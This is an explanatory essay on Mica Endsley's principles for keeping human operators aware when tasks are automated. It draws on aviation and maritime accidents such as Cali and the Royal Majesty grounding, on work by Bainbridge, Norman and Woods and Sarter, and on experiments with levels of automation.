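# Endsley's design principles for keeping operators aware when tasks are automated

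## Situation awareness and what automation does to it

Mica Endsley's design principles are for engineers who automate part of a task but leave a person, the operator, responsible for the outcome. They are meant to ensure that the operator still understands what is going on and can step in when the automation produces an error. Endsley is an American engineer who has studied pilots and other operators since the 1980s and was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force in 2015. She and her co-authors published the principles in a design handbook in 2003 and revised them in 2012.

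Four of Endsley's principles are central. Automation should help the operator understand the situation instead of taking the operator's place. It should have few modes, which are settings that change how it responds to the same input. Its state and actions should be obvious. People should keep a real part in the decisions.

Endsley's principles stem from an objection to the usual case for automation, which is that it relieves people of work. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, the slides for a February 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley argued that people perform well when they are involved in a task and aware of the situation without being overloaded. Engineers had mostly tried to reduce overload and ignored involvement and awareness. They had not reliably reduced overload either. Endsley cited pilots who reported that automation left their workload the same or higher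 in the critical phases of a flight.

### Three levels of awareness

The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of one's surroundings "within a volume of time and space", which limits them to things near enough and soon enough to matter. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 adds "the projection of their status in the near future".

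For a pilot in a descent, reading the altimeter correctly is level 1. Understanding that the aircraft is now lower than the mountains around it is level 2. Foreseeing that the aircraft will hit a ridge if it keeps descending at this rate is level 3.

In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 with an experienced crew hit a mountain on its way into Cali, Colombia. The flight had left Miami an hour and a half late, and the crew accepted a late change of runway. They then typed "R" into the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along a programmed route. On their chart R stood for Rozo, a radio beacon near Cali, but in the computer's database it stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali, and more than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They spent several minutes working out what had happened and turned back towards the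 right course, but kept descending until the ground proximity alarm sounded.

In Endsley's reading, the pilots knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they had any idea how close the terrain was. They therefore had level 1 awareness, at least of the most important number, but lacked level 2. The cockpit display helps explain this. It showed the programmed route from above as a clear magenta line, but didn't show terrain heights or the vertical path. The crew solved the problem with their lateral path, which they could see. Endsley says such a display supports local awareness, meaning that it helps greatly with one goal, here following the line, but gives little help in noticing that another goal has become more urgent.

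Levels 2 and 3 also depend on what Endsley calls a mental model, the operator's understanding of how the system works. A pilot can read the current altitude from an instrument, but must know how the autopilot behaves to predict the altitude a minute from now. Pilots often lack this knowledge. Endsley summed up their complaints as three remarks: "What is it doing now?", "Why is it doing that?" and "Well I've never seen that before!"

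### Out of the loop

An operator who has lost track of the automation and the system it controls is out of the loop. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley introduced as Chief Scientist, describes two delays that follow. The operator is slow to detect a problem, and then slow to diagnose it well enough to intervene. The pilots at Cali experienced both delays, taking a minute to notice the turn and then puzzling over it for several more.

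Endsley traces the condition to three causes, one of which is weak monitoring. People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens, and their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. Trust makes this worse, because an operator who has seen the machine perform well for months has little reason to keep checking it. Operators also usually have other work to do, since freeing them for it is often the reason for automating. The National Academies list the resulting drift of attention as a separate effect.

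Poorer feedback is another cause. When a machine takes over a task, the designer chooses what the operator will see, and the new interface may leave out information the operator used to get just by doing the task. Some interfaces barely show what state the system is in.

The third and least obvious is the shift from active to passive processing of information. A person controlling a process has to predict what it will do, act, and compare the result with the prediction, while someone watching can look at the same numbers and do nothing with them. Bainbridge had already described this difference in process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that operators in control carry in their heads a set of conclusions about the process and their own next moves, which takes time to build up. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for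 the plant. Bainbridge objected to requiring a written log, a common way to make passive operators pay attention, because people can copy down readings without taking them in.

Endsley has a set of principles, not just a rule about displays, because the different causes of lost awareness call for different remedies. A clearer display improves feedback but does little for an operator who is looking elsewhere. The National Academies point out that transparency helps only once the operator's attention is on the system. An alarm can draw that attention without restoring the understanding that active work would have built. If passive processing causes much of the loss of awareness, the operator needs something to do, and the principle of keeping people involved in decisions follows from that.

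### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued more broadly that automation tends to undermine what designers hope to gain from it. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. These are mainly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use, and more of it than usual because something is probably already wrong with the process. Monitoring requires more sustained attention than people can give. Operators must also judge a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than they do. A good automatic controller may hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most investment in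 operator training. Endsley later included a similar idea in what she called the automation conundrum.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and reported no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit on attention comes from vigilance studies of displays on which very little happens. It therefore applies best where automation has made the work quiet, such as on a long cruise or a night shift, and less well in a busy cockpit.

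### Levels, stages, modes, trust and reliance

Anyone automating a task must decide which functions to automate and to what extent, two questions set out in *Designing automation for human use* (*Ergonomics*, 2000). The stage of automation is the part of the work the machine takes over, which can be gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The level of automation is how a task is divided between person and machine, from fully manual to fully automatic. The Air Force report lists six common levels, and Endsley's taxonomy has ten.

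Terrain avoidance illustrates how the stage and level of automation combine. A display that drew the mountains around an aircraft in relation to its altitude would automate gathering the information and some of the interpretation, leaving the pilot to choose a course and fly it. A system that recommended a climb would extend automation to the choice of action. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter automates every stage at the highest level. It monitors for an impending impact, projects possible escape paths, takes control at the last possible instant and returns it to the pilot once the aircraft is flying level again.

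Automation can respond differently to the same input depending on its mode. An operator makes a mode error by acting as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. Endsley gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew seem to have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, that angle would mean descending at roughly 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended three to four times as fast as intended. Training is only a partial defence, since according to the Air Force report even highly trained pilots do not fully understand all the modes of their navigation and guidance systems.

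Trust is the operator's attitude towards the automation, while reliance is whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides its output. The goal in the Air Force report is "informed trust", an accurate sense of when to use the automation and when to intervene, which lies between over-trust (complacency) and under-trust. According to the report, people lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly.

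MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of research on complacency, quotes a definition from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It describes complacency as "self-satisfaction", which can make people less watchful because they assume without good reason that all is well. Self-satisfaction is a feeling and a lack of watchfulness is a behaviour, and one can occur without the other. Bainbridge described two cases that a questionnaire about trust could miss. In one automated plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connected this with the operators' wish to keep their skills and with the boredom of a job that was all responsibility and no activity, although it looks like distrust. She also cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the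 computer added to their work.

### Measuring awareness

Much of the early evidence that situation awareness matters came from accidents. According to Endsley's slides, it was a major causal factor in 88 percent of the accidents associated with human error in a review of major airlines from 1989 to 1992. That figure covers only accidents already attributed to human error, and the analysts had to infer what each crew knew from what the crew did. Experiments need a more direct measure, and researchers have mainly used three methods.

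Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions. In a simulated approach, the experimenter might ask pilots what their altitude is, whether they are above the safe minimum for the area, and where they will be in two minutes. The questions correspond to the three levels, and the experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's records. Critics usually object that the freeze interrupts the work and that the blank screen turns the exercise into a memory test. Operators who choose not to memorize a number because they know where to find it on the display score badly.

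The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) addresses the objection about memory by questioning operators during the task, while their displays are still visible. The main score is how quickly they answer correctly. Knowing where to look therefore counts as awareness, which seems fair for a task in which the display will always be available. But answering the questions adds to their workload, and a question about terrain may remind a pilot to check it.

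In the third method, operators rate their own awareness. Researchers can easily collect these ratings after real or simulated flights, but people cannot lower their ratings for things they don't know they missed. A crew unaware of a mountain might honestly report a good grasp of the situation. Self-ratings may be better evidence of confidence than of knowledge. The publication list of Endsley's company, SA Technologies, includes her 2020 pooled analysis of earlier studies on this problem, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*. It also includes her 2021 comparison of SAGAT, which she invented, with SPAM, and this comparison is a main review of the rival method.

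The choice of measure can decide the result. A route planner that works well and leaves the operator relaxed may raise self-rated awareness, because everything seems under control. It may lower scores in a freeze, because the operator no longer works out the route and so does not remember it. Answers during the task may come as fast as before, because the route is on the screen. Three laboratories, each using a different measure, could then report that the same planner improved awareness, damaged it or left it unchanged, and each would have measured something real. Freeze scores are probably most relevant to a sudden takeover in which the displays fail or mislead, and questions during the task to one in which the displays still work.

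According to the National Academies, Endsley found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, in which awareness predicted performance. That is good evidence that the measures capture something useful. But the count excludes studies that looked for the link and did not find it, and it does not show that automation harms performance through its effect on awareness. To show that, an experiment has to vary the automation and measure awareness separately from performance. If slow recovery from a failure is the only evidence that an operator had low awareness, low awareness cannot also explain the slow recovery.

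## Silent automation in cockpits and on ships, 1983 to 2002

In February 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 hid a developing fault in the way Bainbridge had warned about. The outer right engine slowly lost power, which would normally have swung the nose to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was badly damaged.

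Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, described cockpit automation as strong but sometimes silent. They meant that it can keep acting without new instructions from the crew, while giving them little information about what it is doing or is about to do. A later handbook chapter, *Design for Human-Automation and Human-Autonomous Systems*, uses "strong but silent" for what designers tend to produce when they think only about the technology.

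### Norman's argument about feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that automation mostly worked well in normal conditions but gave crews too little feedback to cope once conditions went beyond its limits. He blamed this lack of feedback for accidents of this kind, which people often attributed to "overautomation". He made the argument in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper written for a Royal Society meeting and due to appear in the society's journal in 1990.

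Norman asked readers to imagine a captain who hands the controls to the autopilot, and another who hands them to the first officer. In both cases the captain has stopped flying, but a first officer who had to correct harder and harder would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain could then have looked for the cause while there was still time.

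A crew reported a similar incident in 1987. They were cruising at 35,000 feet when the second officer saw that one fuel tank was emptying, although he was feeding all three engines from another. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding it level.

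In one sense the pilots had the information all along, because the autopilot turns the same wheel that they use. Norman thought the slow turn was too subtle a cue. He later took part in an informal re-creation of the leak in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel position, even though he had read the report of the original incident. For Norman, a cockpit therefore has to bring the relevant data to the crew's attention as well as contain it.

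Norman also wanted to show that this kind of failure can happen without automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on the approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer had called out that they were too low and got no answer, because the captain was incapacitated and possibly already dead. The first officer did not take over. The captain rarely answered such calls anyway, and he was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. United Airlines had studied the problem in a simulator. Captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

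The Cape Cod crash is good evidence that silence can be dangerous without automation, but weaker evidence that automation takes away only feedback. The captain in the thought experiment is not flying in either version, so the comparison cannot show whether flying would have kept the captain better informed than listening. The first officer at Cape Cod also shows that human partners do not always talk as much as Norman's imaginary one.

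Norman thought feedback was missing because the automation itself doesn't need it. An engineer building a device to hold an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level. Contrary to the usual complaint, Norman concluded that the automation of the time was not powerful enough. It could take over the flying but could not handle every abnormality or report sensibly on its own work, and he thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. Any competent programmer could add a warning for one known problem, such as a growing correction on the control wheel. A general solution would need a system that could work out what the various control settings implied and recognize a fault its designers had not foreseen, and Norman admitted that nobody knew how to build one.

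### Automation surprises

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied how airline pilots dealt with the flight management system. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) combined pilots' descriptions of specific incidents, observations of pilots training for aircraft with computerized cockpits, and an experiment on what pilots understood about the system and how well they kept track of it. For *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), they had pilots fly a full simulated flight.

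The questions that Endsley reported from pilots, such as "What is it doing now?", go back to Earl Wiener's work in the 1980s. Woods and Sarter extended Wiener's list with paraphrases of what pilots had told them, including "How did I get into this mode?", "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

Such questions come up in what Sarter and Woods call automation surprises, where the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. The problem starts well before the crew notices it. A pilot may make a wrong entry, or the system may change mode by itself because of an earlier input, its internal logic and its sensor readings. From then on, the automation is set to do something different from what the pilot expects. The pilot usually learns this from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays,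 for example when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend.

By then the pilot may have little time to react. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute that fails to level off will be 500 feet too high after 15 seconds. A pilot who had understood the mode display a few minutes earlier could have corrected the setting before the aircraft climbed too high.

Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest where three conditions coincide: the automation acts without having just been given an instruction, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. Pilots ask what the automation is doing when feedback is weak, and why it is doing it when they can see its behaviour but don't know the logic behind it. To predict its next action, they need both feedback and an understanding of that logic. Better training could therefore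 help with part of the problem, but *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* states that poor awareness of modes is "not simply a pilot problem".

Incident reports can show that a kind of confusion exists, but not how common it is, because pilots choose what to report and cannot report a mismatch they never noticed. Simulations let the researchers watch the confusion directly. According to Woods and Sarter, the same breakdowns happened occasionally on real flights, usually without significant consequences, though a small number contributed to near misses and accidents. Norman accepted that airline accident rates had fallen as automation spread, so the argument was not that automation had made flying more dangerous overall.

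Woods and Sarter gave much of the credit for the lack of consequences to pilots, who had learned to work around the automation. One training manager told them that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off". Their explanation is plausible, so a good safety record does not prove the design is good. It also makes the theory harder to test, because supporters can blame the design for accidents and credit the crew for safe flights. The simulator studies therefore matter, because they can reveal a misunderstanding even when the flight ends safely.

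The automation also tended to help at the wrong times, a problem Wiener called clumsy automation. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, give the flight management system as an example. It makes level flight easier, when pilots already have little to do, but can make preparing to land harder, because pilots must divide their time between programming the computer, talking on the radio and carrying out the landing procedures. The crew at Cali were reprogramming their computer while preparing to land.

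### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), explains how a loose cable on the first day of the voyage led to the grounding on the second.

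The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna started to separate about 52 minutes after the ship left port on 9 June, and by about 1:10 that afternoon the receiver had lost the satellites for good. The receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from an earlier one using speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. Over about 33 hours the error reached 17 nautical miles, an average of about half a nautical mile per hour.

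The receiver did signal the change. It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total. Its small screen showed "SOL", for no satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning, but the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. It could also trigger an external alarm, but the installer had not connected it. The receiver also marked the position data it sent to the autopilot as invalid.

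STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that mark. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blank fields or a position that had stopped changing. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed other equipment would check the mark. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimate as if it came from satellites, and the map on the main console showed the ship following its planned route.

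The alarm for bad position data also failed. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log and left out the same drift, so they agreed however far off course the ship went. Earlier GPS problems had usually set off this alarm, and the officers had come to rely on it, so its silence probably reassured them.

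The master required the officers to plot the ship's position every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot agreed with the map but could not verify the position. None of them noticed "SOL" or "DR" before the grounding, although they knew what the letters meant and had to read the same small screen to get the coordinates. Bainbridge's objection to written logs, that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, applies here too.

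The ship also had Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found a difference of about one mile. If the drift was steady, the true error was about 14 miles by then. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

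That evening the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. He did nothing when lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. Because the GPS showed the ship on track, he told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Soon after 10:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The ship grounded at 10:25.

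Better feedback could have changed this at several points. A loud alarm that continued until someone silenced it would have alerted the officers to the fault shortly after they left Bermuda, with more than a day to fix it. From then on, the main console could have shown that the position was an estimate and given the time of the last satellite fix. It could also have drawn a circle around the ship that grew with the possible error. At the actual rate of drift, the error would have been about six nautical miles after 12 hours.

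An automatic comparison with Loran-C could have caught the error on the first day as well. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, so an alarm set at 200 metres would have gone off constantly. An alarm set at two miles would have sounded by about 7 p.m. on 9 June, roughly 27 hours before the grounding, if Loran-C remained that accurate further out at sea.

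The depth alarm was the last chance to prevent the grounding, and it could have sounded as much as 40 minutes beforehand. The officers normally set it to 3 metres of water under the keel at sea and to zero in port, where it would otherwise go off continuously. On this voyage, it was still set to zero at sea.

Norman's diagnosis fits the loss of GPS very well, since the receiver detected the problem within minutes and the officers still didn't know about it more than a day later. It fits the last two hours less well. The lights and the discoloured water were visible without any display, and others on watch told the second officer about them. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, which also cited poor training and poor equipment design. The console was also worse than silent, because it displayed a wrong position as clearly as a correct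 one.

STN Atlas had anticipated part of this. In its manual, the company warned of the possibility that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and it proposed automating the oversight too as the next step.

### Observable and directable

Woods and his colleagues proposed that designers make automation a "team player". *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) sets two requirements for this. The automation should be observable, meaning that users can see what it is doing and will do next in relation to the process it controls. It should also be directable, meaning that users can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene.

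To make automation observable, the group wanted feedback to show events, trends and coming changes instead of raw status. Suppose an autopilot has used 60 percent of the correction available to it, and this is rising by five percentage points per minute. The position of the control wheel shows the pilot only the current value. A better display would show when the correction began, how fast it is growing, and that at that rate the autopilot will reach its limit in eight minutes. The pilot could still be wrong about the cause, but would know there was a problem and how long there was to solve it.

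The Royal Majesty also shows poor directability, because its officers could control the system only if they knew a workaround they had found by trial and error. When GPS reception was bad, the ship's position on the radar map jumped around and the alarm sounded. The officers had to switch the autopilot from following the route to holding a course before they acknowledged the alarm. If they acknowledged it first, the autopilot accepted the bad position.

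Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, based the idea of a team player on how people work together, which depends on predicting each other. Klein, Woods and other members of the group listed the requirements in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*. They described an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a shared display, and the brigade commander telephoned a staff member to check that he or she had seen it. People on noisy radio links say "roger" to confirm that they have heard a message. An alarm that continues until someone acknowledges it provides similar confirmation, whereas the Royal Majesty's one-second chirp ended whether or not anyone had heard it.

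*Ten challenges* points out that making automation more adaptable may also make it less predictable. A system that changes its behaviour to suit the situation might be more useful on average but leave its operator unsure what it will do next.

### Interruption and clutter

More feedback is not always better. One of the pilot complaints Woods and Sarter collected was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." They argued that when something goes wrong, people need more information and communication just when they have the least attention to spare. A message that is useful during a quiet cruise may be a nuisance during an approach. But a wrong mode is most dangerous during an approach, so designers cannot hold every message until the pilot has time.

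Norman was equally critical of alarms. Designers usually gave each instrument its own threshold and buzzer, which produced many unreliable alarms. He wanted something closer to the informal talk of a good crew, which is continual but unobtrusive. He conceded that attempts to build this tended to produce a "back-seat driver" that second-guessed every action.

The depth alarm on the Royal Majesty shows the drawback of frequent alarms. It was useless on the night of the accident because someone had turned it down to avoid constant noise in port. Officers might also have disconnected the continuous GPS alarm that the NTSB recommended if they had to silence it every time reception failed. Before the company moved the antenna in February 1995, reception had often failed for a few minutes at a time. A temporary notice on the console for short losses, followed by an alarm if the signal did not come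 back, would probably have worked better.

Extra displays can also cause problems. Sarter and Woods's 1993 report describes operators who get lost among many computer screens and see only a small part of the system at a time. Displaying only changes should help, because operators then have little to look at during a steady flight. But someone has to decide which changes deserve attention, so Norman's problem of faults that nobody foresaw remains unsolved.

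### Agreement and disagreement with Endsley

Both Endsley and Woods's group want displays to help operators know what the automation is doing and predict what it will do. Both also hold that people need a good mental model. Endsley's principles on modes serve the same aims.

Endsley looks for the fault first in what the operator knows, while Woods's group looks first at how well people and machines coordinate. A SAGAT freeze on the Royal Majesty would have shown that the officers did not know their position, but not that the autopilot was built to disregard a mark from the GPS receiver. An engineer could have discovered that without questioning any of the officers.

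The more important disagreement is over whether taking people out of the work is itself harmful. Norman concluded that the major culprit was the lack of continual feedback and interaction, rather than being out of the loop itself. Endsley thinks that passive processing damages awareness even when the information is there. The US Federal Aviation Administration sided with her in its design standard *Automation*, which states that awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively" and requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at any level of automation. The two camps overlap somewhat, since the standard lists a 1992 paper by Sarter and Woods among its sources for this.

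Norman's position, or at least his emphasis, also shifted. In a later essay about self-driving cars, he recalled arguing that automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because supervisors would become complacent. That is much closer to Endsley's view. Even if a car described its actions perfectly, a driver who had stopped paying attention after hundreds of uneventful hours might miss the description.

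Accidents cannot show whether feedback is all that matters, because operators such as the Royal Majesty's officers had both poor feedback and little active part in the navigation. An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same displays but letting only some people make the decisions. Both groups should recover equally well when the automation fails if only feedback matters, but the people who had been making the decisions should recover faster if Endsley is right.

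## Experiments on how much to automate, 1995 to 1999

Endsley and Esin Kiris had already run an experiment close to the one needed to test Endsley's view against Norman's. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), they had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. They varied how much of the deciding the system did, then made it fail and timed how long people took to decide without it.

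### Choosing a route with an expert system

The decisions were about driving, like this problem from an earlier experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1993), reported in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*. A driver who is running late reaches the edge of a town with enough money for only four gallons of fuel. The freeway would take 2 hours 10 minutes and 4.2 gallons, a two-lane highway 2 hours 30 minutes and 3.2 gallons, and a one-lane road 3 hours 5 minutes and 3.0 gallons. The expert system gave the two-lane highway a probability of 63 percent, the freeway 25 percent and the one-lane road 12 percent.

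Someone working alone has to notice that the freeway needs too much fuel, rule it out and take the faster of the other two roads. Someone who accepts the expert system's top recommendation gets the same answer without having to think about fuel. If the driver then found some spare change for fuel, only someone who had worked out the route would know that the freeway needed just 0.2 gallons more than the car had.

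The 1995 experiment had five levels of automation. At the first, people decided alone. At the second, called decision support, an expert system recommended an option and the person chose. At the third, the system chose but needed the person's consent to act. At the fourth, it acted unless the person vetoed its choice. At the fifth, full automation, the person had no part in the decision.

After the expert system failed, people who had been working under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. Intermediate levels of automation slowed people less. Only level 2 awareness followed a similar pattern. People who had left the decisions to the expert system still knew the basic facts (level 1), but they understood less well what those facts meant for the decision (level 2).

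Endsley and Kiris concluded, largely by elimination, that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Poorer feedback was unlikely because the underlying information stayed on the screen when the decision was automated. Fading vigilance was also unlikely because participants were given a series of problems rather than a quiet display to watch for hours. Participants also did not report different workloads at different levels of automation.

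That is evidence against the idea that people recover equally well as long as they have the same information, but it is weaker evidence that low awareness caused the slow decisions. Awareness and decision time both got worse as the expert system took over more, but the level of automation could have affected each of them separately. Someone who has been accepting recommendations also has to change how they work when the recommendations stop, which may take time however well they understand the situation.

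### The case for an intermediate level

Researchers widely expected an intermediate level of automation to avoid both the passivity attributed to full automation and the fatigue attributed to manual work. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) described the assumption that more automation improves performance and reduces workload, while a medium amount keeps operators involved enough to preserve their awareness and manual skill. They added that few studies had tested this systematically and that the results were mixed.

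David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had worked with Endsley at Texas Tech University, made the fullest early argument with her in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997). Like Bainbridge, they objected to automating whatever a computer can do and leaving the rest to the operator. They wanted designers to also consider what the person could do, and what the person would need to do after a failure.

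An intermediate level of automation should keep the operator actively processing information because some parts of a task require much more understanding than others. To plan a route around a storm, a pilot has to know where the storm is, where it is moving and how much fuel is left. Holding the new heading for twenty minutes takes effort but adds little to that understanding. A computer could therefore do the steering, which would save the pilot a lot of work and reduce awareness only slightly.

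### Ten ways to divide a task

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) splits control of a system into four functions: monitoring displays to see the system's state, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. It defines ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
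|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
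| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had published a ten-level scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment. Endsley and Kaber intended their scale for a wider range of work, including flying, air traffic control and advanced manufacturing, where people have several goals, competing tasks and little time.

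The levels are not in strict order of automation. At level 6 the computer helps select an option, while at level 7 the person selects alone, but only from options the computer generates. The table is more useful for finding pairs of levels that differ in a single function. Levels 3, 5 and 7, for example, differ only in who generates the options. If people do better at one of these three levels, the reason is probably how the options are generated.

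Suppose a line of thunderstorms lies across an airliner's route. The plane can go around the northern end, which adds 15 minutes, or the southern end, which adds 10 minutes but crosses higher ground.

Under Batch Processing, the pilot studies the weather, thinks of both detours, chooses the southern one and enters the headings and altitudes for the autopilot to fly. Kaber (2000), in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, compared this level to the speed, heading and altitude modes of the MD-11 airliner. Under Decision Support, the computer lists detours with their times and fuel costs. The pilot picks one or devises another, and the computer flies it. The closest match Kaber found in the MD-11 was programming a flight plan into the flight management system. The simulator he was building could also offer pilots a choice of predefined routes. Under Supervisory Control, the computer finds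 the detours, chooses the southern one and flies it, while the pilot watches and can step in with a new plan.

If the storm then drifts south and the automation fails, the pilot using Batch Processing already knows about the northern detour and its drawbacks. The pilot using Decision Support has at least compared the two routes. The pilot under Supervisory Control may know only that the aircraft turned south, and has to evaluate the routes from the beginning. If the passive-processing account is right, recovery should be fastest with Batch Processing, slower with Decision Support and slowest under Supervisory Control.

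With Batch Processing, a pilot who has entered five headings for the autopilot to fly in turn may be planning the sixth when the autopilot fails on the second, a drawback that mattered in the experiment.

### Clearing targets against the clock

Thirty university students took part. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a display at different speeds. A student earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the centre first. Partly eliminating a box earned nothing, and there were always more boxes than a student could eliminate, so students had to plan which ones to target.

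Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and each time the student had to run everything manually for one minute. The other two trials measured awareness, with three SAGAT freezes in each.

While the automation worked, students gained most from help with implementing actions. They dealt with considerably more boxes under Action Support and Batch Processing than under Manual Control, and more than at the levels where the computer also helped generate options.

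Contrary to the expectation that advice helps, Endsley and Kaber found that performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suggested overload as the reason. This is plausible because students who shared the job had to do some inventing of options and some reading of the computer's list while the boxes kept moving. Students who worked alone or chose from a fixed list had only one of these tasks.

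Other studies had found similar problems. Endsley and Kiris described a 1990 experiment by Selcon in which an expert system displayed the probability that each option was right. Seeing the probabilities sped up people's decisions when one option was clearly ahead, but slowed them when the probabilities were close. In a study using a simulated flight, the effort of asking an expert system for advice worsened overall performance, but performance rose above the unaided level when the advice appeared automatically. So the problems with joint generation may come partly from how the computer presents its options, which a better interface could fix.

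Some researchers have criticized taxonomies like this one for treating people and machines as interchangeable. According to the National Academies, Kaber and Endsley have both defended them as a systematic way to study how automation affects people, and as giving the vague term "semi-autonomous" an exact meaning. The result on joint generation supports both sides. A simple list of who does what would not predict that a person and a computer together can do worse than either alone, but researchers needed a taxonomy to discover this.

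Who selected the option made surprisingly little difference to performance. Students did about as well when they chose from the computer's options (level 7) as when the computer also made the choice (level 9). The number of boxes that reached the centre was highest under Manual Control and lowest under Rigid System and Automated Decision Making, the latter of which had the student and computer generate options together. A designer who most wanted to avoid overlooking anything would therefore choose a different level from one who wanted to get the most done.

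### Recovery and the cost of queuing

When the automation failed, students who had been queuing boxes in advance, as they did under Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, took longest to recover. They also dealt with fewer boxes in the manual period that followed. Students who had been picking boxes one at a time, with the computer helping to eliminate them, recovered better.

Kaber and Endsley thought that queuing let students concentrate on future boxes and ignore what was happening now, including that the computer had stopped. Batch Processing was therefore among the best levels in normal operation and among the worst after a failure. Action Support avoided much of that problem. The two levels differ only in implementing, which the student shares with the computer under Action Support and leaves entirely to the computer under Batch Processing.

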